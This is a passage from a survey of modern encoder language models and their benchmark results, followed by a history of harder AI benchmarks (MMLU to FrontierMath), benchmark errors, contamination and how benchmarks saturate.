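After DeBERTaV3 came out in 2021, most researchers turned from encoders to large decoders that could perform new tasks from a prompt. People kept using encoders, mostly old ones, for search, classification and filtering. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) reports 90 million Hugging Face downloads of BERT-Base in March 2025. Interest in building new encoders revived with projects such as MosaicBERT in 2023 and grew with ModernBERT in December 2024. Developers still test new encoders on GLUE. Unless noted otherwise, GLUE scores below are development-set averages over the eight tasks other than WNLI.

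### Why encoders stayed in use

A search system can use an encoder to turn every document into a vector in advance. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector too, and the system returns the documents with the most similar vectors. Many chatbots look up text this way before they answer. Other encoders flag toxic prompts or pick out the better web pages for training larger models. These jobs require only a vector or a label for each text, not generated prose, and they often involve millions of texts, so cost matters a great deal.

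Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so an encoder with 150 million weights needs about a fiftieth of the computation of a decoder with 7 billion. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), who introduced ModernBERT in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, measured speeds on a single consumer graphics card with texts averaging 256 tokens. At those speeds, ModernBERT-Base would process a million such texts in about 29 minutes, BERT-Base in 47 minutes and DeBERTaV3-Base in two hours.

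Encoders also use context on both sides of a word, which matters more for representing a text than for continuing one.

### What ModernBERT changed

ModernBERT comes in two sizes, with 149 million and 395 million weights. It keeps BERT's masked language modelling but hides 30% of the tokens and drops next-sentence prediction. Warner and colleagues trained it on 2 trillion tokens, including code, while BERT's training text had 3.3 billion words. It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, 16 times BERT's limit. Most of its other changes came from recent decoder models.

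One is rotary position encoding. BERT adds a position vector to each word vector. ModernBERT instead rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, then

$$(R_m q)\cdot(R_n k)=q\cdot(R_{n-m}k)$$

so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens and not on where they are in the text. Suppose the query and the key are both (1, 0) and each position adds 10 degrees. At positions 2 and 5 they point 30 degrees apart, and their dot product is cos 30°, or 0.87. At positions 102 and 105 it is the same. Real vectors have many pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own speed.

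ModernBERT also limits attention in most layers to a window of 128 tokens around each token. In every third layer, each token can attend to the whole text. For a text of 8,192 tokens, a full layer needs 67 million attention scores per head and a windowed layer about 1 million. In trial runs on up to 100 billion tokens, using windowed layers did not reduce performance on downstream tasks.

The third change, unpadding, saves work on texts of different lengths. A graphics processor handles texts in batches, and older encoders pad the shorter ones with dummy tokens to match the longest. With texts of 100, 200 and 500 tokens, BERT processes 1,500 positions, but only 800 hold real tokens. ModernBERT joins the texts into one run of 800 tokens and prevents tokens from attending to neighbouring texts. This explains most of its speed on mixed lengths. When every text has 512 tokens, BERT-Base is faster,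 at 180,000 tokens a second compared with ModernBERT's 148,000.

### ModernBERT's narrow lead on GLUE

ModernBERT-Base scored 88.4 on GLUE, and Warner and colleagues called it the first base-sized encoder to beat DeBERTaV3-Base, which scored 88.1. The lead comes from RTE and MRPC, where ModernBERT was 3.6 and 2.7 points ahead. On the other six tasks, DeBERTaV3 was ahead by an average of 0.8 points. For RTE and MRPC, Warner and colleagues started from a ModernBERT already fine-tuned on MNLI, a method Phang and colleagues introduced in 2018. They took DeBERTaV3's scores from an earlier paper instead of fine-tuning it themselves. The larger DeBERTaV3 scored higher than the larger ModernBERT, 91.4 to 90.4, and about half of that gap came from CoLA.

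ModernBERT's advantage was much clearer on BEIR, whose search tasks cover subjects such as medicine, finance and fact-checking. BEIR's usual metric, nDCG@10, scores the first ten documents a system returns. A relevant document at rank $r$ adds $1/\log_2(r+1)$ to the total, which is then divided by the best possible total. On a 100-point scale, a query with one relevant document scores 100 if that document is ranked first, 50 if it is third and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

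An encoder needs fine-tuning before it can search. Developers usually give it queries from MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, and train it to make each query's vector more similar to the right document than to wrong ones. If $s_0$ is the query's similarity to the right document and $s_1,\ldots,s_n$ are its similarities to the wrong ones, the right document gets a probability $p$, and the loss is its negative logarithm:

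$$p=\frac{\exp(s_0/\tau)}{\sum_{i=0}^{n}\exp(s_i/\tau)},\qquad L=-\log p$$

Here $\tau$ is a constant. If $\tau=0.1$ and the similarities are 0.8 for the right document and 0.6 and 0.5 for two wrong ones, the right document gets a probability of 0.84 and the loss is 0.17.

After this kind of training, ModernBERT-Large scored 44.0 on BEIR and BERT-Large scored 38.9. DeBERTaV3-Large, which produces poor vectors for whole texts, scored only 25.6. This weakness almost disappeared when Warner and colleagues kept a separate vector for each token and matched query tokens with document tokens one by one. DeBERTaV3-Base then scored 47.1, close to BERT-Base's 49.0, though the training procedure also differed.

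### NeoBERT and mmBERT

In *NeoBERT* (2025), Le Breton, Fournier and colleagues used GLUE to choose their model's design. They trained ten models for a million steps each, adding one group of changes at a time. Replacing BERT's books and Wikipedia with a large web collection raised the GLUE average by 3.6%, the largest gain, and doubling the number of weights raised it by 2.9%. Switching to the tokenizer from Meta's Llama models lowered it by 2.1%, so they went back to BERT's. They kept two changes that had slightly lowered the score, a new optimiser setup and a higher masking rate, because they expected these to help in longer training, though they lacked the resources to test this.

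NeoBERT has 250 million weights and scored 89.0 on the GLUE development sets, about four points above the 85.2 that Warner and colleagues list for BERT-Large. The gap looks like almost seven points in the NeoBERT paper's table because the table gives BERT-Large's test average, 82.1, alongside the other models' development scores.

Le Breton and colleagues criticised GLUE for its small datasets, sometimes ambiguous labels and narrow range, since four of its nine tasks are about entailment. They still reported NeoBERT's GLUE scores so that readers could compare it with older encoders, but they put more weight on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. Its English part then had 56 datasets covering seven kinds of task, including search, grouping similar texts and rating how similar two sentences are.

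MTEB scores depend heavily on fine-tuning. DeBERTaV3 scores very poorly in every such test, but the order of the other encoders can change with the fine-tuning method. Le Breton and colleagues fine-tuned every model with the same procedure, and NeoBERT averaged 51.3, BERT-Large 49.1, ModernBERT-Large 46.9 and DeBERTaV3-Large 27.1. Weller and colleagues used a different procedure and a newer version of MTEB, and ModernBERT-Large beat BERT-Large by 55.0 to 53.8.

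mmBERT applied ModernBERT's design to other languages. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *mmBERT*, trained it on 3 trillion tokens, starting with 60 languages, then 110, and adding the rest of its 1,833 languages only in the last 100 billion tokens. It scored 86.3 on the English GLUE, compared with 83.3 for XLM-R, the multilingual encoder from 2019 that it was meant to replace. On questions in Faroese, one of the late additions, it scored about 76 F1, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 67.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 69.8. Those were leading general models in 2025, although stronger ones have since replaced them.

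Marone and colleagues list ModernBERT-Base at 87.4 on GLUE, a full point below its creators' figure. Both teams are careful and they have members in common, yet their scores for the same released model differ by more than ModernBERT's lead over DeBERTaV3.

### DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT on the same French text

ModernBERT's creators did not publish its training text, so outsiders could not tell whether its results came from the design or the data. For *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Wissam Antoun and two colleagues at the French institute Inria trained a base-sized ModernBERT on the same 275 billion French tokens used earlier to train a DeBERTaV3 and a RoBERTa. They trained another on a trillion tokens of more carefully filtered French text. The table gives averages over five fine-tuning runs, with F1 scores for question answering and named-entity recognition, and accuracy for the other tasks.

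| Design | Entailment (XNLI) | Questions | Names | Product reviews | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 81.8 | 80.4 | 92.0 | 95.1 | 92.0 |
| ModernBERT | 83.3 | 81.3 | 92.0 | 95.2 | 92.8 |
| ModernBERT, filtered text | 83.7 | 81.1 | 91.8 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 84.8 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 93.1 |

DeBERTaV3 beat ModernBERT on every task, even though it went through the training text only once and ModernBERT went through it more than three times. The older design learned more from each token, but it needed about seven times as much GPU time per token. DeBERTaV3 took about 2,700 GPU-hours to train on 275 billion tokens, while ModernBERT took 1,300 for a trillion. Much of that difference arose because nobody had adapted the software to DeBERTa. ModernBERT was less stable in fine-tuning and sometimes failed completely on the question-answering task.

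The comparison controls for data but doesn't separate the effects of two other differences, DeBERTaV3's form of attention and its use of ELECTRA's training task. It also doesn't include a search task, on which DeBERTaV3 would probably have lost badly.

The filtered text barely changed the final scores. The Inria team suggested that either the models had stopped benefiting from better data or the French tests had become too easy to show the benefit.

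### Ettin: encoders and decoders from one recipe

Devlin and colleagues compared BERT with a left-to-right version of it in 2018, at one size. Weller and colleagues, most of them at Johns Hopkins University, repeated the comparison at six sizes, from 17 million to a billion weights. They trained each Ettin encoder and a decoder of the same shape on the same public text, about 2 trillion tokens. The two differ only in their training objective and in whether a token can use the words after it. Both do well against other models of their size. The encoder with 150 million weights scored 88.9 on GLUE, slightly above ModernBERT-Base, and the billion-weight decoder averaged 59.0 on ten tests for decoders, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B.

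The encoders were better at classification and search. On MNLI, the encoder with 150 million weights scored 89.2%, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. The decoders were better on average at tasks that involve generating or continuing text. Exceptions included a set of school science questions, on which the 400-million-weight encoder scored 35.6% and the matching decoder scored 33.6%.

Weller and colleagues also tried converting a trained decoder into an encoder by letting it use context on both sides and training it to predict hidden words for another 50 billion tokens. This barely helped on MNLI but helped a lot on search. Even so, the converted 400-million-parameter model scored 41.4 on search, compared with 42.2 for the model trained as an encoder from the start.

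### When next-word prediction comes first

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, reached the opposite conclusion about conversion. They trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or a billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then ran more than 15,000 fine-tuning experiments. Every model could use context on both sides during fine-tuning, so the experiments isolated the effect of pretraining.

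Masked language modelling was better overall, especially for answering questions. Next-word prediction was as good or better for finding names, and it depended less on the choice of learning rate. Models trained this way also learned faster. For about the first quarter of training, they were ahead on classification and question answering too, probably because they learned from every token.

For a fixed training budget, combining next-word prediction with masked training, in which the model predicts hidden words, worked best. Models that spent the first quarter of their steps on next-word prediction and the rest on masked training consistently beat models that used only masked training. In another test, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues took one model already trained on each method and gave both 22,000 more steps of masked training. The model that had started with next-word prediction ended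 up clearly ahead on classification and level with the other on search and question answering.

Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of training. After 100 billion tokens, a decoder still benefits from its fast start, but after 2 trillion the encoder has caught up. That fits the learning curves, but the experiments also differ in how much of their total training the converted models spent predicting hidden words. The share was about a third for Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' models and about a fortieth for Weller's. A longer conversion might have closed the gap in Weller's experiments.

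Developers still have a practical reason to convert decoders, since large, well-trained ones already exist. Weller and colleagues noted that the leading models on MTEB had 7 billion weights or more. They guessed that an encoder with 3 billion would beat them, but nobody had trained one. *NeoMME* (2026) lists two families of converted decoders from 2026, LFM2.5-Encoder and BidirLM.

### Higher GLUE scores, worse search

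Park and colleagues found in October 2026 that hiding fewer words, which raises GLUE scores, lowers BEIR scores. The table gives results for their encoders with 150 million weights:

| Share of tokens hidden | BEIR | GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 43.5 | 89.5 |
| 15% | 43.8 | 88.9 |
| 30% | 44.2 | 88.3 |
| 50% | 45.0 | 87.5 |
| 5% and 50% mixed, separate output layers | 45.1 | 89.4 |

For the first four models, the GLUE ranking is the exact reverse of the BEIR ranking, so choosing a masking rate by GLUE would produce the worst search model of the four. The last row shows Park and colleagues' remedy, in which each batch contains some texts with few hidden words and some with many. Each kind has its own output layer, so the two do not make conflicting updates to the same weights.

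When encoders were trained on up to 8.8 trillion tokens, their GLUE and SQuAD 2.0 scores levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion, and their BEIR scores earlier still, although the models kept getting better at predicting hidden words. Tests that have become too easy cannot fully explain this, and smaller encoders seem to reach a limit of their own. BEIR scores were still below 50, and on GLUE a model with 1.3 billion weights scored 91.8, compared with 88.9 for one with 150 million trained with the same masking rate.

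The resulting model, UltraBERT, combines mixed masking with distillation from the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder. The table compares it with other encoders, using Park and colleagues' figures. SQuAD 2.0 scores are F1 on the development set.

| Model | Year | Weights | GLUE | SQuAD 2.0 | BEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 334 million | 85.2 | 81.8 | 38.6 |
| RoBERTa | 2019 | 355 million | 88.9 | 89.4 | 42.8 |
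| ModernBERT-Large | 2024 | 395 million | 90.4 | 89.8 | 45.2 |
| NeoBERT | 2025 | 222 million | 89.0 | 86.6 | 42.9 |
| Ettin | 2025 | 395 million | 90.8 | 90.4 | 45.9 |
| LFM2.5-Encoder | 2026 | 355 million | 89.2 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| UltraBERT | 2026 | 380 million | 91.0 | 90.9 | 47.7 |

LFM2.5-Encoder, a converted decoder, is barely better than RoBERTa on GLUE but beats it by 4.5 points on BEIR. DeBERTaV3-Large, from 2021, is not in the table, but its scores of 91.4 on GLUE and 91.5 on SQuAD 2.0 are still higher than UltraBERT's.

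### What a GLUE score still tells

GLUE scores are now of little use for comparing large encoders. In the five years after DeBERTaV3, the best average rose by less than half a point, and only with models of a billion weights or more. Teams also choose their fine-tuning settings on the same development sets they use to report results. Warner and colleagues searched over four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three training lengths for each task, up to 48 combinations. These averages also can't be compared with the human score of 87.1, because that score is for the test sets and includes WNLI.

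GLUE is more informative about small encoders. The Ettin encoders' scores rise steadily from 79.2 with 17 million weights to 87.2 with 68 million, two points above BERT-Large. In November 2026, Shtopko and colleagues reported 86.0 for an encoder with 31 million weights, compared with 83.5 for the Ettin model of that size. Gaps this wide are unlikely to be noise, and they matter to anyone running a classifier on a phone. The average can still mislead. Shtopko's multilingual model scored 0.9 points lower than the English one, but 0.8 of those points came from CoLA, which tests whether a model can recognize acceptable English.

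The main results for ModernBERT, NeoBERT, mmBERT, Ettin and UltraBERT do not include a score on SuperGLUE, the obvious harder replacement for GLUE. Their developers kept GLUE, partly because every older encoder already had a score on it, and added tests of other abilities, such as searching, grouping texts, and handling code and long documents. These tests are closer to what people use encoders for, and they revealed a weakness in DeBERTaV3 that harder entailment questions would probably not have revealed. Researchers still copy GLUE's format for languages that lack such a test, as *ltzGLUE* (2026) does for Luxembourgish.

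## The harder tests that followed SuperGLUE

Encoder developers still report GLUE scores, but by 2021 the best models had little room left to improve on either GLUE or SuperGLUE. Researchers followed these benchmarks with harder tests, including MMLU, BIG-bench, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. None of these comes with thousands of labelled training examples, and specialists wrote many of the questions. More recently, evaluators have also tested models on long tasks instead of questions.

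### MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the MMLU benchmark in September 2020, a few months after GPT-3 appeared. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues noted that models had beaten people on GLUE within a year and almost matched them on SuperGLUE about a year after its release. Yet models were still far worse than people at understanding language as a whole, so the tests had to be missing something. Existing benchmarks also hardly tested what models learned from the large amount of text about law, medicine and physics in their pretraining data.

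Students collected 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four possible answers. Hendrycks and colleagues did not remove questions that models could already answer.

MMLU comes with only five solved examples per subject, which go into the prompt. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and the most probable letter counts as its answer. This format suited GPT-3, which had just done respectably on SuperGLUE with 32 examples per task. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions were close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best score at launch, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a version of T5 that other researchers had fine-tuned on different question-answering datasets.

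Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the 95th-percentile score of real test-takers where they could find it and otherwise made an educated guess. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023.

### BIG-bench and the tasks that models could not do

BIG-bench, from 2022, was meant to show what language models could and could not do. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that 450 authors from 132 institutions contributed 204 tasks, including logic puzzles, biology problems and tests of social bias.

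Most later work used a subset called BIG-Bench Hard. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists five rules for choosing its tasks. Four were practical, such as dropping tasks with fewer than 103 examples or without a human score. The fifth dropped every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average human rater. Models therefore started out behind the average human rater on all 23 remaining tasks, because the fifth rule had removed the tasks where they were ahead.

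By February 2025, the best models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, and developers had stopped reporting their scores on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the older benchmark had also been easier than it looked. Eight of its 23 tasks had only two possible answers. In a task where models named a shape from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the letter L appeared three times.

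Kazemi and colleagues replaced each old task with a harder one and kept revising the new task until two reference models, both from Google, scored below 70% on it. Making questions longer was not always enough. One old task asked for the truth value of expressions like "(not True) or False". When they added many more clauses, a reference model wrote the expression as a line of Python and still got it right.

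The best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on the new test and the best model specialised in reasoning scored 44.8%. Both figures are harmonic means, which punish low scores even more than the geometric mean does:

$$H=\frac{n}{\frac{1}{x_1}+\cdots+\frac{1}{x_n}}$$

A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50% but a harmonic mean of 18%, so part of the headroom at launch came from the choice of average.

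### MMLU-Pro: ten answers instead of four

After GPT-4, scores on MMLU barely rose for more than a year. GPT-4o, a clearly better model, scored 87.4% in 2024, one point more than GPT-4. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) introduced *MMLU-Pro*, a test meant to distinguish such models again.

MMLU-Pro tested eight small models, with 6 to 13 billion weights, on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them got right. It added harder questions from science sites and college exams, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra wrong answers, so that most questions had ten options. Because the filter used weak models, it removed questions that were easy for almost any system and did not target the mistakes of the leading ones.

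GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, 14.8 points less than on MMLU. Having more options explains only a little of this. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest. With four options, a score of 87.4% means

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.874,\qquad k=0.832$$

With ten options, a model that knows 83.2% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 0.832 + 0.168/10, or 84.9%. Fewer lucky guesses would thus lower the score by 2.5 points, and the other 12 points of the drop must come mostly from harder questions and more tempting wrong answers. MMLU-Pro did separate models better, with GPT-4o leading GPT-4-Turbo by nine points, compared with about one on MMLU.

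### Humanity's Last Exam rejects what models can answer

By January 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI responded with a test meant to be the last broad academic exam with short, checkable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

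Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam first had to try each question on several leading models, and the system rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then chose from these. Scores at launch ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores were "partially by design".

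The scores were above zero because a model may fail a question once and solve it the next time. If a model has a 10% chance on each of 1,000 questions, filtering out those it answers correctly in one round removes about 100, and the model will still get about 10% of the remaining 900 right. Phan and colleagues therefore warned against treating small changes near zero as progress.

They thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, *Watson & Holmes* reported a top score of about 38% on the public leaderboard. Many stronger models have come out since. By late 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had moved the full exam to its list of legacy tests and was using a selection of 1,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

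### FrontierMath's hardest tier lasts 14 months

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. *Thinking Machines* (2025) reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped develop it. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematician who later wrote problems for it recalls that the benchmark was a response to an AI system's silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The best models initially solved about 2% of the problems, and the organisers expected them to stay below 5% for years. Within months, models were solving 10% to 25%.

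Epoch AI then commissioned Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that might each occupy a professional mathematician or a very gifted graduate student. Each answer generally had to be an exact number of about 20 digits or more, so that a program could check it but nobody could guess it. Epoch AI thought some of the problems might "remain unsolved by AI for decades", a phrase that *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes with slightly different wording.

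The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%. In May 2026, the system described in *AI co-mathematician* solved 23 of 48 private problems (48%), with no limit on how much text it could generate. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 remaining private problems (97.6%). It had also solved the last problem that no earlier AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

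Epoch AI corrected the test between the last two scores. In May, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share with errors at 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

Of the original 50 Tier 4 problems, 19 had errors. If each error made the official answer wrong, a perfect system could have scored only about 60% to 65% on the private problems, and the 23 problems answered correctly in May were about three-quarters of those without errors. The rise from 48% to 97.6% therefore overstates how much models improved that summer.

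For Epoch AI's next test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A system has a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models scored 0%.

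### Wrong answers and leaked questions

MMLU's answer key had errors too. Experts who reviewed its questions for MMLU-Pro found 350 with a wrong official answer and 385 that were unsuitable, such as those missing a picture they needed. If the two groups don't overlap, they make up 4.6% of MMLU. The experts did not check the questions the filter had removed. Errors on this scale make the last few points of a score meaningless, but they cannot fully explain why scores stalled at 86% to 87%, since later models passed 90%.

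Making the test harder introduced new mistakes. The experts found that 1,953 answer options for MMLU questions were marked wrong but were right. Yubo Wang and colleagues traced such cases mainly to the extra options that GPT-4-Turbo had written.

Benchmarks are also threatened by contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into training text. OpenAI had already looked for it with GPT-2 and GPT-3. MMLU was exposed from the start because its questions came from public websites. Later designers kept some questions private. Humanity's Last Exam has a hidden set alongside its public one, and tests with private material make up 60% of Artificial Analysis's current index.

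FrontierMath was a special case because OpenAI, which paid for it, had access to many of the problems. *Thinking Machines* reports that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with scores on problems whose solutions Epoch AI held back. On Tiers 1 to 3, where OpenAI had every problem but not every solution, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On Tier 4, where Epoch AI held back the second group's problems as well as their solutions, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison gives no good evidence of a leak. However, the Tier 4 groups had only 28 and 20 problems, too few to rule out a small leak.

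A larger drop appeared on ExploitBench, which tests finding and exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the benchmark and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Models may have trained on public descriptions of the historical flaws. The new flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain all of the 61-point drop.

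### From questions to long tasks

In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete rather than the percentage of questions they answer correctly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, many of them in software, and defined a model's time horizon as how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. If a model finishes most half-hour tasks, half of the two-hour ones and few that take a day, its time horizon is two hours.

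Time horizon has no maximum, but any set of tasks can measure it only up to a limit. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, those tasks can't distinguish a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 40. METR built longer tasks, and in November 2026 its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The longest in March 2025 was about an hour.

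Longer tasks cost much more to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars.

Artificial Analysis has made a similar change. Its current index tests models on editing real software projects, automating office work and running scientific analyses. Tests in which models use tools count for 70% of the score. Several of these tests now have version numbers, and the firm retires old versions as it adopts new ones. This is close to the "moving post" that Nie and colleagues wanted in 2019.

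A test can also leave models room to improve by requiring consistency on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) groups simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, into families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right, but on average they got all four right in only 85.8% of families. Much of this drop is expected, since a model that gets 97% of prompts right and makes independent errors would get all four right 88.5% of the time. The lower figure may still be more useful to someone who relies on a model all day.

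### Do newer tests wear out faster?

For each test, the table gives the best score at launch and a later score that marks when the test stopped being useful. If no such later score is available, it gives the latest known result. GLUE's figures are nine-task test scores.

| Test | Published | How its designers made it hard | Best at launch | Later position | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
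| GLUE | April 2018 | Included tasks with little training data | 70.0 | 88.4 in July 2019, above the human score | 15 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | Dropped tasks that BERT did well on | 71.5 | 90.3 in January 2021, above the human score | 20 months |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Used exam questions, with no model filter | 48.9% | Over 90% by January 2025, above the expert estimate | At most 52 months |
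| BIG-Bench Hard | 2022 | Dropped tasks on which a model beat the average person | Below people on every task | Over 90% by February 2025 | 2 to 3 years |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | Dropped questions that small models solved | 72.6% | A legacy test by late 2026 | Under 2½ years |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Rejected questions that leading models solved | 13.4% | About 38% in February 2026 | 13 months |
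| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | Late 2024 | Used unpublished problems by mathematicians | 2% | 50% by mid-2026, before the corrections | About 18 months |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | Used research-level problems | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026, after the corrections | 14 months |

Later benchmarks did not always last less time than earlier ones. MMLU lasted longest, even though nobody had filtered it against models. Tier 4 lasted about as long as GLUE, but its best score rose by more than 90 points in that time, compared with 18 for GLUE. Starting scores depend partly on the filter, and the end points range from the average score of some crowdworkers to a guess at what top exam candidates would score.

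*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a benchmark can rank models but can't measure the distance between them, because one point may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one. Counting points gained per month therefore wouldn't show how fast models are improving, and a ten-point gain on MMLU can't be compared with a ten-point gain on Tier 4.

Comparing only the second half of each test's history at least removes the effect of a low starting score. MMLU took up to 52 months to go from 49% to over 90%, while FrontierMath's Tier 4 took four months to go from 48% to 97.6%. That is a big difference even allowing for the corrected problems, but it may be specific to mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically,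 which lets developers train models on a great many problems. FrontierMath's exact numerical answers can be checked this way. Humanity's Last Exam, which also asks about hummingbird bones and Biblical Hebrew, had a slower first year, and noze notes that GPT-6 Astra came last on it in OpenAI's own comparison of leading models.

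## Does benchmark-led progress reinforce itself?

The history from GLUE to FrontierMath looks like a cycle. A shared score attracts effort, and the effort raises the score. High scores then lead someone to build a harder test, chosen to be difficult for the best models, which attracts effort again. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar life cycle, in which a new benchmark is either widely adopted or abandoned. Those that are adopted go through an active period, mature, and are often followed by a new version.

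The cycle reinforces itself only if each link causes the next and each turn makes the following one stronger or faster. There is good evidence that higher scores on at least one major test reflected real gains. The evidence for the other links is weaker, and there is little sign that the cycle as a whole speeds up.

### Researchers concentrate on a few tests

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers use datasets. They took their data from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning papers and results, and counted how often papers on each of 133 tasks used each dataset. They summarised the counts with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, and the $n$ datasets average $\bar{x}$ uses, the coefficient is

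$$G=\frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose ten papers choose among four datasets, with seven using the first and one using each of the others. The coefficient is then 0.60, the same as the median across tasks in 2020.

Between 2015 and 2020, the coefficient rose by about 0.11, after allowing for the size and age of each task. The rise was smaller in NLP and appeared under only some statistical models. In the median NLP task, 76% of the datasets in use had been created for that task, compared with 53% in computer vision.

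Most benchmarks never become a common measure. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used the same catalogue and found 1,318 NLP benchmarks with at least one result, only half of which had results from three or more dates. Among NLP datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. However, Ott and colleagues estimated from a sample of 20 datasets that the catalogue held about a third of all record-setting results, so some of these benchmarks were used more than it shows.

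Ott and colleagues compared 20 much-used datasets from 2018 with 20 little-used ones to find out what makes a dataset popular. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did. This fits the first link, but the other 13 popular datasets became popular without a leaderboard. The popular datasets were also more likely to come from a leading company or university (50% compared with 20%). A leaderboard may attract researchers, or well-known groups may add leaderboards to datasets that would have been popular anyway.

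GLUE's later history also counts against a strong version of the first link. Most researchers moved from encoders to large decoders after 2021, even though GLUE and SuperGLUE still offered a public score to beat.

### Higher SQuAD scores carried over to new questions

Scores can rise unevenly once people start working on a test. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 histories of record scores by shape. In 460 the record grew fairly steadily, in 378 it rose early and then levelled off, and in 241 it stayed almost flat for a long time before jumping. They included only histories with at least five records over at least a year, so these figures leave out tests that nobody pursued.

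Scores may rise without systems getting better in general. If many teams submit to the same hidden test and build on whatever scored best, they gradually select systems that happen to suit those particular questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen without anyone cheating. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) looked for it by making new test sets for SQuAD 1.1 and running more than 100 systems from its leaderboard on them.

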